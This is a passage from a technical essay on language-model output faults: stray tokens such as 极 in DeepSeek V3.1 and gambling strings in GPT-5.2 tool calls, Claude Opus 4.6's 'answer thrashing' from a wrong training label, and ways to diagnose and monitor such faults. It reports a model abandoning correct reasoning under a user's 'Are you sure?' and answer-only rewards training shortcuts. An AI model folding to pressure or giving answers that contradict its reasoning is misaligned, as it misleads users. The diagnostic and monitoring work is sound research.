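This would explain why the stray character is 极 rather than another, and why it appeared in both models, which share the DeepSeek-V3 base. It fits the published examples less well, because `time.Second` is neither long nor repetitive and the reply isn't about to end there. For the hypothesis to hold, the tendency to produce 极 at the end of replies would have to have spread to the middle of words.

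In Tencent's CodeBuddy, DeepSeek V3.1 once output an advertisement containing 极. Once the character is in the context, a model tends to continue with text that followed it in training, so the advertisement suggests that DeepSeek's training data included spam, but it doesn't explain why the model produced the first 极.

Only DeepSeek could search the training data, or the rewards used afterwards, for the cause. OpenAI did this kind of search when its models began using more goblin metaphors, a much more harmless habit. *Where the goblins came from* traces the increase to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. So training can spread an odd word well beyond the setting where it was rewarded, and a company with the right records can find out why.

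### Quantisation and number formats

*Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, by alexchenyu, describes an apparently similar problem in a quantised copy of R1-0528, one whose weights are stored in fewer bits to save memory. When given a prompt of more than 50,000 tokens of English with code or markup, vLLM intermittently returned text with 极 in the middle. Clearing caches and matching the tokeniser versions didn't help.

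The report attributes the error to quantisation and a misaligned tokeniser, which together supposedly turned a token such as `_St` into 极. A general misalignment is unlikely because the rest of the English text was readable, which also makes an off-by-one error unlikely. Quantisation is more plausible, but alexchenyu didn't run the same prompts on the unquantised model. Huang's observation suggests that R1-0528 may have had the tendency anyway, and the very long prompt is another possible trigger.

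Heavy compression can't be the whole cause in V3.1, because the character also appeared on DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek trained V3.1 with 8-bit weights and activations, so running it in an 8-bit format doesn't in itself lower its precision. Hosts can still get details of the format wrong, and DeepSeek's instructions to them mention two possible mistakes.

One possible explanation involves the router. V3.1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and a router chooses which groups of parameters, called experts, to run. DeepSeek tells hosts to keep the correction values for this choice in 32-bit precision. Rounding them could send a token to different experts when two experts' scores are nearly tied. On 26 August 2025, five days after V3.1's release, *fix DeepSeek e_score_correction_bias dtype to fp32* (Li, 2025) changed vLLM to load these values in 32 bits. The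 timing is suggestive, but Li doesn't mention 极 and gives no test results.

The other instruction concerns scales. In the 8-bit format, a group of numbers shares one scale factor, and V3.1's format, UE8M0, can store only powers of two. If a group needs a scale of 3 and software changes it to 4, every number in the group becomes a third too large. A user on V3.1's Hugging Face page asked why the scales in one part of the attention mechanism weren't powers of two. DeepSeek later acknowledged the same flaw in V3.1-Terminus, the update that was supposed to fix the stray characters. Since the flaw was still present after the fix, it can't have been enough on its own to cause them.

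The evidence best fits an explanation in which something in training gave 极 too high a score in certain contexts, and differences between serving stacks affected how often the model output it. An experiment could separate these two causes by running the same prompts through V3.1 at native precision, at 4 bits, and with the router's values rounded, and recording the difference in score between the correct token and 极 each time.

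### What DeepSeek changed in V3.1-Terminus

On 22 September 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released V3.1-Terminus and promised "no more random chars". Its Chinese announcement is more cautious, using a word that means "eased" for both mixed Chinese and English text and occasional abnormal characters. The English model card also describes such cases as reduced. None of these three sources gives a cause, and neither does VentureBeat's *DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus launches with improved agentic tool use* (2025), which repeats DeepSeek's description.

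Terminus has the same network structure as V3.1 and uses the same chat template, except for its search agent. DeepSeek changed the weights. If the stray characters became rarer on a host that changed nothing else, the old weights must have contributed.

There is little public evidence that Terminus fixed the bug. The Cursor user wrote that it did, but was still waiting for Cursor to adopt it. DataFunTalk's *DeepSeek‑V3.1‑Terminus Fixes the ‘Extreme’ Bug and Outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes an informal retest in which the new model wrote five timer programs without the character. If the old model had put 极 in one program in ten, it would still have written five clean programs by chance 59 percent of the time.

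The fault may have been rare on DeepSeek's own systems, because its scores on two coding tests barely changed between V3.1 and Terminus. LiveCodeBench went from 74.8 to 74.9 and Aider-Polyglot from 76.3 to 76.1. If the character had often broken programs, these scores should have had more room to improve. Scores on some agent tasks did rise, such as Terminal-bench from 31.3 to 36.7, but DeepSeek had also worked on its agents, which could also explain the gains. The cause of the stray 极 has not been established.

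### GPT-5.2: unrelated text after a correct call

In January 2026, a developer reported a similar fault in a closed model in a post titled *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens*. The prompt told GPT-5.2, which was serving as a telephone assistant, to act through a small set of functions, including `set` to record a fact and `msg` to speak to the caller. The model wrote a complete `set` call containing a phone number, then added the unrelated Chinese characters 乐盈. The temperature was 0 and the reasoning effort was "none".

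The developer saw more and more of these endings, and the same ones kept recurring. They included gambling site names, the Thai word for "thirty-one", fragments of Georgian and Armenian, and the programming phrase `declare function`. Each came after a valid call, so a parser that stopped at the closing bracket could have run the call and ignored the rest.

A polluted vocabulary is the likely source of the gambling terms. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) found that more than 40 percent of the Chinese tokens longer than two characters in GPT's vocabulary referred to pornography or online gambling. But the paper also covers GPT-4.1, and the developer never saw the fault with that model. A polluted vocabulary makes these strings available as single tokens, but it doesn't explain why a model selects them.

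Their position may be a clue, because after a complete call the model should produce a control token that ends its turn. In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, a user running GPT-5.4 without reasoning posted output with gambling phrases between a function's name and its JSON arguments. The arguments were readable and named an insurance provider, but the tool never ran. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models put a control token in about that position. If GPT-5.4 uses a similar format, it is producing junk in place of control tokens.

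Software that wrongly blocked a control token would produce this result. As in Anthropic's compiler fault, greedy decoding would then pick the highest-scoring token that remained, even though all the remaining tokens had low probabilities. But weights that score junk tokens too highly would produce the same output, and one could distinguish the two causes only by examining the logits.

Other reports show the same pattern, but there are fewer independent cases than threads. *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* and *Is ChatGPT hacked?* contain an identical garbled call, so they probably describe one incident. In the first thread, a Codex user saw Chinese only when the context was long. *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* describes a case where internal metadata and then gambling words again appeared at the end of finished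 text, in this case a normal progress report.

The telephone developer also used GPT-5.2 to grade the assistant's conversations. In one case, the grader returned a misspelled label for corrupted output and began a sensible explanation that located the problem after a particular `set` call. When it seemed about to describe the stray text, it began repeating the code for a vertical tab endlessly. The grader had evidently identified the fault before its own output became corrupted. Checking the JSON format during generation might not have stopped the repetition, because a JSON string can contain any number of vertical tabs.

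The stray tokens may have caused the grader to fail, as the developer believes, but the grader was the same model and could have failed in the same way on clean input. Regrading the conversation with the stray text replaced by an ordinary Chinese word would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Tokens that a model cannot read

Researchers also use the name "glitch token" for a fault that starts in the prompt. *Problematic Tokens* (2024) attributes it to a mismatch between the text developers use to build the vocabulary and the text they use to train the model. A string that is common in the first gets its own token, but if it is rare or absent in the second, the token's vector stays poorly trained and carries little information about what the string means.

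Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes the usual test, which is to ask the model to repeat a string and write nothing else. When given ` Nameeee`, with a leading space, DeepSeek took it for an emoji or a mathematical expression. A model that fails this test has misread the question, rather than formed the right answer and then lost it.

极 doesn't fit that description. It appeared in the output without developers having to put it in the prompt, and it is a common character that must have appeared often in V3.1's training data. Its low token number also suggests that it was frequent, since vocabularies of this type generally number frequent strings first.

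The strings from GPT-5.2 may belong to both groups. The user in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* pasted the garbled output back into ChatGPT, which couldn't read the Thai text after an opening 【 bracket until the user deleted the bracket. Gemini, which has a different vocabulary, read the output easily. The telephone developer's list of stray tokens includes that bracket joined to a Thai phrase meaning "read the full text". If the whole string is one poorly trained token, deleting the bracket would make the tokeniser split the phrase into more familiar pieces. Asking GPT-5.2 to repeat each string on the list in an otherwise empty conversation would show which ones it can't read.

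## Claude Opus 4.6: working out one answer and writing another

During training, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a right answer it had just worked out with a plausible wrong one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls this "answer thrashing" because the model swings back and forth between two answers. The stray characters from DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5.2, by contrast, were unrelated to the surrounding text.

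### A triangle with an area of 24 or 48

The published example is a geometry problem whose last step is to solve $-\frac{1}{2}S = -12$ for the area $S$ of a triangle. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives 24. The model first wrote 48, redid the multiplication, got 24, and then announced 48 as its final answer. It alternated between the two answers many times, with remarks such as "I keep writing 48 by accident". In its reply to the user, it correctly derived $S = 24$ and then gave the area as 48 cm².

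Anthropic found a number of such cases in training and had seen the same behaviour in Opus 4.5. It didn't see it in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to arise often outside training. The system card gives no rate for thrashing. (It does give a figure of 0.5 percent of training episodes, but this refers to an internal feature associated with panic, which was also active in many calm transcripts.)

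Anthropic confirms that the training label for this problem was wrong. The correct area is 24, but the model received a higher reward for answering 48. Thrashing often occurred on problems with wrong labels.

### How a wrong label can teach a wrong answer

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a wrong answer only if the model sometimes gives it. Suppose the model attempts the triangle problem eight times and answers 24 seven times and 48 once, perhaps by missing a factor of two. If the label is 48, the average reward is 1/8. In the simple form of reinforcement learning we used to explain invented fields, the attempt that ended in 48 gets a push of $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$, and each of the others gets −0.125. If all eight attempts had ended in 24, their rewards would have been equal and training on them would have changed nothing.

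If the reward depends only on the final answer, a response that derives 24 and then writes 48 earns as much as one that reaches 48 through an arithmetic mistake. Sound algebra still earns reward on many correctly labelled problems, so training can leave the model's algebra intact and teach it to answer 48 on this problem. The response in the published example ended in 48, so it would have earned the higher reward.

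From then on, two influences compete whenever the model writes the answer. Let $d$ be the amount that the derivation adds to the logit of 24, and $m$ the amount that the learned association adds to the logit of 48. If the two numbers are otherwise equally likely and no other token competes, then

$$p(24) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,m-d}}$$

Some invented values show how the model could calculate correctly and still give the wrong answer. Just after "(−12)(−2) =", the derivation strongly supports 24, so with $d = 10$ and $m = 6$ the model writes 24 with a probability of 98 percent. After "The answer is", the calculation is further back and the memorised answer fits better, so with $d = 6$ and $m = 8$ the probability of 24 falls to 12 percent.

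The model can notice the mistake and still repeat it, because the problem statement stays in the context and triggers the same association at the next attempt. Each 48 already written may also make another more likely, as failed calls did in Gumaan's experiments, although copies of 24 accumulate in the context too.

### What Anthropic found inside the model

An attribution graph estimates which internal features contributed to an output. For the answer "48", the graph led back to a feature that promotes writing 48 and was already active in the problem statement, before the model began its derivation. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal vectors in words. For a token in the problem statement, the oracle produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

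Both results support the idea that the model had memorised 48, but they come from a single transcript. The graph is an estimate, and the oracle can generate a plausible but false description. A more direct test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and check whether the model then writes 24, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

Another feature, which represents admitting to a slip of the tongue or a typing error, was active in many thrashing transcripts. The model might represent 48 as a slip, or the feature might be responding only to the many written apologies in the transcripts for typing the wrong number.

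### An output fault or a conflict within the reasoning?

There is a good case for calling this an output fault. The derivation is complete and correct, and replacing one number would repair the reply. The model also repeatedly identifies 48 as wrong. The reasoning was intact by the definition used here, since its text contains the right answer.

The weights themselves seem to have given 48 a high score, and nothing outside the network appears to have failed. In Anthropic's compiler fault of August 2025, by contrast, the model gave the right token the highest probability and the software discarded it. A better parser couldn't recover 24 here, and greedy decoding would still output 48 wherever it ranked first.

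The last 48 may not have been a slip. Before replying, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would accept 48 and move on, and later that it would type 48 because its fingers were "possessed". It had given up on the correct number by then, so its final answer followed from its reasoning. The earlier slips look more like output faults.

In an interview before release, Opus 4.6 described thrashing as a case where something "external to its reasoning" overrides the model's computation. Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed, so its description may repeat Anthropic's explanation. The description is also misleading if "external" means outside the model, because the same weights produce both the derivation and the memorised answer.

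The fault is best described as a conflict inside the model that shows when it chooses a token. Correcting the label and training the model further would address the cause. An engineer could test the explanation by changing the triangle's dimensions so that its area is 30. If the model derives 30 and still writes 48, the wording of the problem is triggering the memorised answer.

### Thrashing on variable names

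Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, also thrashed in training. Anthropic estimates in the model's system card that this happened in about 0.01 percent of transcripts, about 70 percent less often than in Opus 4.6's training. If the 0.01 percent refers to Mythos Preview alone, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03 percent, or one transcript in 3,000.

Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the correct output in its visible reply. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list, which a program could easily mistake for a lack of results.

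Anthropic also revised its explanation, because wrong labels didn't account for every case. Some thrashing involved variable names in code, which suggests that any memorised sequence can cause it. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of online notes on the system card, describes one example in which the model kept producing `UseFieldNameByDefault` instead of the intended `UseDefaultIfEmpty`. A common sequence in the training data could cause this even if no reward label favoured the wrong name.

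### Correct logic with the wrong final word

Researchers have counted similar errors under several names, including "reasoning–output dissociation" and "unfaithful conclusion". *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) gives a simple example of an unfaithful conclusion, in which a model correctly derives that $x = 5$ and then concludes that $x = 7$.

Logic puzzles are useful for measuring this because a program can check every step. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) tested five models on puzzles that used standard logical operators and operators with made-up names. For example, TARN gives True only when both of its inputs are False. Each problem defined the operator, assigned a value to every variable and asked for the result of a chain such as ((A TARN B) TARN C).

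Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong when the chain had seven operations. In all 31, the written steps were correct and the last step gave True, but the model answered False. The same thing happened in 17 of its 19 errors on chains that mixed different operators. GPT-4o made no errors on the 450 seven-step problems.

Rao and colleagues used a program to confirm the pattern in a second set of 34 errors. They also showed each of the original 31 responses to Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced. Sonnet 4 answered correctly for all 31 and GPT-4o for 30, so the right result was clear from the text.

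In every seven-step error, the model answered False when the correct answer was True, although the correct answers were split about evenly between the two. A tendency to answer False may therefore have competed with the derivation, as the memorised 48 did, but nobody has identified its source. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model starts to have trouble extracting the answer from its own text at seven steps. That doesn't explain why it made only 5 errors in 450 eight-step problems.

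The error rate was about 6 percent at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, so random sampling wasn't the cause. But when the researchers reran the original 31 problems at temperature 0, the fault recurred only 46 percent of the time. This suggests that True and False had nearly equal scores, so small numerical differences between runs could decide the answer.

The prompt may have contributed too. It told the models to answer with only True or False, but Sonnet 4 wrote about 350 tokens of reasoning anyway. A different prompt, which made the model write out each lookup before filling in a final answer, eliminated the errors on 300 problems. The errors may depend on an unusual conflict between the requested format and the model's tendency to reason first.

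### Right reasoning under pressure from a user

Questioning a correct answer can also cause a model to give a reply that contradicts its reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked Qwen3-32B a question and then challenged its answer eight times without offering new evidence. In one example about where tonsil tissue occurs, the correct option was C. After a single "Are you sure?", the model again concluded C in its reasoning but gave D in its reply.

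To grade the reasoning, a judge model extracted the option it ended on, without seeing the question or the correct answer. GPT-4o then checked 100 cases in which the reasoning was right but the reply was wrong. It extracted the same option as the judge in 86 cases and a different one in one case, and found no clear conclusion in the other 13.

The table covers questions that the model had initially answered correctly. The last column multiplies the two before it.

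| Question set | Reasoning mode | Changed to a wrong answer | Reasoning still right at the first change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 12.0% | 50.7% | 6.1% |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude from the rise to about 50 percent that reasoning creates the gap, but the last column shows a smaller effect. Reasoning mode made correct reasoning followed by a wrong reply somewhat more common, but it mostly prevented the cases in which the model's stated reasoning also went wrong. The samples are also small, with 67 changed answers on MT-Consistency and 40 on MMLU-Pro in reasoning mode. On GSM8K arithmetic, where the answer is the result of the last step, the reasoning was still right in only 32 percent of 25 changed answers.

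The researchers also measured the probability of each option at the point where the answer would begin. In 84 percent of the cases where the reasoning was right but the reply was wrong, the correct letter was the most probable option. They think attention to the user's suggested answer then overrode it. Random sampling could explain some of these cases. The correct letter had an average probability of 0.82, so sampling would sometimes pick another letter, and the researchers looked only at responses that ended in a wrong one. Rerunning these cases with greedy decoding would show how many of the errors came from chance.

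An automatic repair made the replies worse overall. When a reply disagreed with the reasoning, the model wrote a new reply to match the reasoning. On MT-Consistency, this corrected 13 percent of the replies it changed and harmed 56 percent. The reasoning often discussed the user's wrong option too, and the model could choose that option instead.

### What happens when training rewards only the answer

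Several studies of models that read images or video have found the same mismatch after reinforcement learning. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Video-R1-7B on MMVU, a set of questions about videos, in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*. The model reasoned correctly but chose the wrong answer in 18.4 percent of samples, and reasoned incorrectly but chose the right answer in 2.5 percent.

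They also compared a related model before and after training that rewarded correct final answers. According to GPT-4o-mini, the share of MMVU responses in which the reasoning matched the answer fell from 82.3 to 79.7 percent. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, it fell from 85.2 to 81.3 percent. Human experts also found drops, but they checked only 50 responses from each set, so each drop amounted to two or three responses.

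*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning matched the final answer in about 719,000 responses from the training of four Qwen vision-language models. Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more frequent. When the two disagreed, the answer was correct more often than the reasoning. The count also includes reasoning that reached no conclusion, so many of the mismatches did not involve a correct derivation.

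Rewarding only the final answer can train a model to use a shortcut that bypasses its written steps and produces the labeled answer. This may be why Cao and colleagues saw right answers after faulty reasoning. When the label is wrong, as it was for the triangle, the shortcut produces a wrong answer after sound reasoning.

This doesn't explain Video-R1-7B's 18.4 percent, unless many of its labels were wrong. Another test by Huang and colleagues may help explain it. They kept a model's reasoning text, reordered the answer options, and asked the model to choose again. After reinforcement learning, the model picked the same answer only 49.8 percent of the time on MMVU. Reasoning text often ends with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)", and a model that copies the letter will choose the wrong option when C stands for a different answer.

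Both teams added a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a set of visual puzzles, Cao and colleagues reduced mismatches from 16.3 to 3.4 percent, while accuracy rose only from 76.1 to 76.6 percent. Such a reward wouldn't fix a wrong label. In the triangle problem, a response that wrongly derived 48 would earn the most, so training could remove the visible contradiction by making the reasoning wrong as well.

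### Why a correct derivation may not have produced the answer

The wrong label on the triangle problem made Opus 4.6's memorised answer differ from the one it derived, which revealed that the response drew on two sources. If the label had been correct, the model might have memorised 24, the same answer it derived, and the response would have looked like flawless reasoning even if the number came from memory.

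Researchers usually test whether written steps matter by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes too. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows a serious problem with this method. In worked solutions to GSM8K problems, the last line often states the answer. When Garcia corrupted the final third of each solution, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Most of the original drop therefore came from changing the stated answer, not the reasoning.

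Garcia also gave models correct solutions with a wrong answer in the last line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63 to 100 percent of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30 percent, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1 percent. Small models can evidently fail to use a correct derivation in their prompt. The result for the largest model suggests that this weakness alone doesn't explain thrashing in Opus 4.6.

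Models also keep writing steps after their answer has settled. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared reasoning text with an internal signal of the answer and examined about 168,000 steps where the two didn't match. The signal had already stabilised in 37 to 75 percent of them, depending on the model. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing other steps lowered it more. Garcia found that models settled on an answer early in fewer than 5 percent of cases. The two results are compatible if models use the first part of a derivation to reach the answer and then keep writing.

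Restarting the model partway through its reasoning gives better evidence that it could reach the right answer. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) did this at many points in solutions to AIME 2024 problems. In some cases, most of the new endings agreed on the correct answer although the original response had given a wrong one. In those cases, the early steps were evidently good enough to lead to the right answer, and the original response went wrong near the end. But like any rerun, a restart doesn't show that the model had settled on that answer the first time.

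## How to tell an output fault from a reasoning error

The seven cases have different causes and need different repairs, but they can look alike to a user, who sees something broken at the end of plausible work.

| Case | Where the fault entered | What the user saw | Evidence that reasoning was intact | Did it persist through the context? | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition loops | Weights and context, often made worse by greedy decoding | A phrase or failed call repeated until a limit | Weak, except in pure copying tasks | Yes, each copy favoured the next | Partly, training against loops or blocking the repeated string |
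| Opus 4.8, printed commands | Probably the generation of the opening tag | A command in the chat and unchanged files | Readable file names and arguments | Yes, through saved broken calls | Rewinding or summarising the conversation |
| Opus 4.8, invented fields | Probably the weights, in some long sessions | A rejected edit and a retry | Old and new text correct to the byte | Possibly, since fresh prompts worked | Strict mode |
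| Kimi K2 on vLLM | Chat template and parser | An agent that stopped without acting | A complete call in the raw output, for the ID fault only | Yes, through short IDs and stray list code | Corrected template and settings |
| Anthropic's servers, 2025 | Routing, chip configuration and compiler | Worse answers and stray characters | Good for the compiler fault, weak for the routing fault | Not through the text, though routing was sticky | Rerouting, rollbacks and exact top-k |
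| DeepSeek V3.1 | Probably the weights, with differences between hosts | 极 inside correct code | Replacing one word repaired the code | Reportedly, after the first 极 | Reportedly, new weights |
| Opus 4.6, answer thrashing | Weights trained on a wrong label | 24 derived, 48 written | The derivation itself | Probably, within one response | No published fix |

A strange symptom isn't necessarily better evidence of an output fault than an ordinary one. The repeated 48, for example, looks like a typing error but came from the model's training.

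In *When Tool Calls Succeed But Nothing Happens*, Bob (2026) reports that GLM-5.1, used through OpenRouter, achieved nothing in 9 of 13 sessions. Bob wrongly assumed at first that the model wasn't good enough for the work. A transcript showed about 20 sensible tool calls whose results had all come back empty. Bob blames the provider's connection, but a fault in Bob's own harness could look the same. Four sessions did achieve something, so the results may not have been missing in every session. Reading one transcript took less than five minutes and was more informative than the failure rate.

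### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose an agent reports that it has raised a timeout to 60 seconds, but the file still has 30. Seven tests can help locate the fault.

An engineer should save the raw response before any parser reads it, along with the exact prompt, sampling settings and any token probabilities. If the saved text contains a correct, well-formed edit that never ran, the parser or harness lost it. If the edit has a wrong tag, the fault arose before parsing. If there is no edit, the model may never have written one, or a server may have removed the call before the customer received the response, as may have happened in ACE Blog's recording of Opus 4.8.

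A tool call can also change after the parser has read it correctly. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) follows calls through five stages, from the harness that writes out the arguments to the program that reads them again. A change at one stage can hide changes at later ones, and ordinary logs don't record what each stage received, so the engineer needs a record from every stage. This record should be made without executing the call, because running it again could repeat its effects.

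An engineer can **replay the same context** by sending the saved prompt many times, with recorded tool results in place of live tools. A fault that returns every time probably has a stable cause, such as the weights, the context or the template. An intermittent fault suggests random sampling, nearly tied tokens or a single bad server. Neither pattern is conclusive. Sticky routing can make a server fault look stable by sending every replay to the same bad server, and Claude Sonnet 4's wrong final words returned in only 46 percent of reruns at temperature zero.

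If the fault disappears under greedy decoding, random sampling may have picked an unlikely token. If it remains, the wrong token probably either had the highest score or was chosen after the software discarded a better one. But greedy decoding can change the whole response and makes loops more likely. Where the interface allows it, a cleaner test is to keep the saved response up to just before the fault and regenerate only the rest.

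One test is to constrain the format. If strict mode produces the correct edit, the model can express the right action when the format is enforced. If the edit is still wrong, the model may not have worked it out, or the grammar may have blocked a token it needed. Format constraints also affect models differently. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89.3 and 88.7 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems when reasoning freely, but their results diverged sharply under format constraints.

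If a fault disappears after **a change of host or hardware**, with the same weights and prompt text, the serving stack contributed to it. If it appears everywhere, the weights or context are more likely causes, although two hosts can share faulty software. Changing the host also changes several settings at once. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), providers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them.

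Numerical differences between hosts can be harmless too. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's tokens with those of a trusted copy of the model. Running the copy in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM produced differences about as large as those from compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits. A difference in the scores therefore has to be linked to the symptom before it can be considered the cause.

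The engineer replaces each broken tool call in the history with a correct one of similar length. If the next call works, the broken calls were causing the fault to repeat, although something else must have caused the first broken call.

The engineer can turn off tools and schemas and ask in plain text which line should change and to what, after removing any earlier reasoning that states the answer, since the model may just copy it. A correct reply shows that the model can work out the edit from this context, and a wrong one suggests a reasoning error. A correct reply doesn't rule out an earlier reasoning error, because a direct question can draw attention to a detail that the model missed the first time.

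Each change also needs a control test on steps that worked before. If a new setting repairs half of the failed steps but breaks many of the working ones, it has changed more than the fault.

### Two cases worked through

Kimi K2's raw responses point to two different faults. Some contain a complete tool call under a short ID, so the fault is in the parser. Others contain only ordinary text. A poor decision by the model is an unlikely cause, even though the output looks like one, because the same requests produced far more valid calls when run on Moonshot's service instead.

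That comparison doesn't identify the faulty component. The vLLM engineer found it by building the prompt separately. Strict mode might have made some calls succeed, but it would have hidden the fact that the marker was missing from the prompt. A plain-text question sent through the same faulty template would have had the same problem.

For Opus 4.6, the raw response already contains the wrong answer of 48, so the parser and harness didn't cause the error. Anthropic hasn't published results for the other tests, so the outcomes below are predictions. Greedy decoding should still give 48 wherever that number has the highest score. A grammar that requires a number would allow both 24 and 48. Changing the host should have little effect.

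The plain-text test would be more useful. The model should answer 24 when asked only to multiply −12 by −2. If it switches to 48 when the triangle problem is present, the memorised answer is interfering and the fix has to come from training.

### How many runs a rare fault needs

If each call has an independent probability $q$ of a fault, the chance of at least one fault in $n$ calls is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

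At a fault rate of 0.1 percent, a session of 200 calls has an 18 percent chance of at least one fault. An engineer needs about 3,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing one, since $\ln(0.05)/\ln(0.999)$ is about 2,994. Fifty clean replays would therefore be almost no evidence against a fault this rare.

These numbers change if faults cluster in a few sessions. Suppose every call fails in one session in 1,000 and no calls fail in the rest. The average rate is still 0.1 percent per call, but a user has only a 0.1 percent chance of getting a broken session. A test of 3,000 calls from 15 sessions would have only a 1.5 percent chance of including the fault. Opus 4.8's malformed calls may have clustered this way, so a test needs many separate sessions as well as many calls.

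Confirming a partial repair takes even more data. To detect a fall in the fault rate from 0.1 to 0.05 percent with the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, an engineer needs about 47,000 independent calls before the repair and as many after it. Replaying contexts known to trigger the fault takes far fewer calls, but it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

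### Monitoring a running system

No single measure covers all seven cases, but most of those below need little enough compute to run on every response.

| Monitor | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parse failure rate | Unreadable calls / attempted calls | Calls that the parser never noticed |
| Schema failure rate | Rejected calls / parsed calls | Wrong values in the right format |
| Stop-reason mismatch | Responses whose label and content disagree / all responses | Printed calls that the server treats as ordinary text |
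| Missing actions | Announced actions absent from the log / announced actions | Actions that the model never announced |
| Repeated n-gram share | $1-d/m$, where $d$ of the $m$ sequences of $n$ tokens are distinct | Loops that change their wording |
| Compression ratio | Original bytes / compressed bytes | A short loop in a long response |
| Unexpected scripts | Letters from scripts absent from the prompt / all letters | A wrong word in the expected language |
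| Token surprisal | $-\log p(y_t)$ for each chosen token $y_t$ | Wrong tokens with high probabilities |

Parse and schema failure rates should be reported with the number of successful calls, because otherwise a repair like the one to Kimi K2's template can appear to have made things worse. Schema checks also miss calls that are well formed but wrong. *StateMirror* (2026) confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls in 80,036 runs of a coding agent. The harness rejected 4,880 of them, and the other 4,715 were detected only when execution failed.

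Some wrong tool calls run without an error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that when a wrong argument fit the schema and was executed, the agent failed two thirds of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. The paper recommends logging the executed calls and their results and checking the agent's answers against them. Comparing the arguments with the user's request might also catch errors such as a search for the wrong city.

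Matching announced actions to the log requires some tolerance for delay, because a model may announce a call, reason further and then make it. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) uses a judge model instructed to count an announced call as omitted only if the agent never makes it during the turn. This rule would still count an agent that drops a plan for a good reason as a failure, so a person needs to review some of the alerts.

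The repeated n-gram share detects loops best when computed over a short stretch of text. A ten-token phrase repeated 100 times contains 997 four-token sequences, of which only ten are distinct, so the share is 0.99. If the same loop comes after 19,000 tokens of varied text, the share for the whole response is only about 0.05. A monitor that computes the share over the last few hundred tokens would catch it. Tables, code and long strings of zeros also score high on this measure and on the compression ratio, so a high score alone shouldn't stop a response.

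Token probabilities can help separate causes. A stray character with a probability of 0.001 suggests an unlucky draw or a selection fault, while one with a probability of 0.9 suggests that the weights or context caused it. The server must record the probabilities before it filters the tokens, because a fault like Anthropic's compiler bug inflates the probabilities of the tokens that remain.

When faults are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of faults and wrongly flags 1 percent of good calls. At a fault rate of 0.1 percent, 100,000 calls would give about 99 true alerts and 999 false ones. Only about 9 percent of the alerts would be real, so it would be better to use the monitor to select responses for review than to block them.

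### Detecting a change in the served model

If complaints begin on the day a served model changes, the change is an obvious possible cause. Moonshot's vendor verifier compares tool calls across hosts, and other tests check for any change in a model's output.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a host's replies with those from a trusted copy of the model. If the host serves the same model, one of its replies and one from the trusted copy should match at as many positions, on average, as two replies from the same source. With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across changes such as compression and hidden watermarks. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints, some of which differed more from the reference weights than a different model would.

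Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send only the letter "x" and request one token with its log-probabilities. Identical requests give slightly different values, so the test averages several requests from each period. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ before and after a suspected change, and $k$ tokens appear in the samples, the test computes

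$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

It then shuffles the samples between the two periods to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one observed. In detecting small deliberate changes to open models, the test scored 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Model equality testing scored 0.670. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

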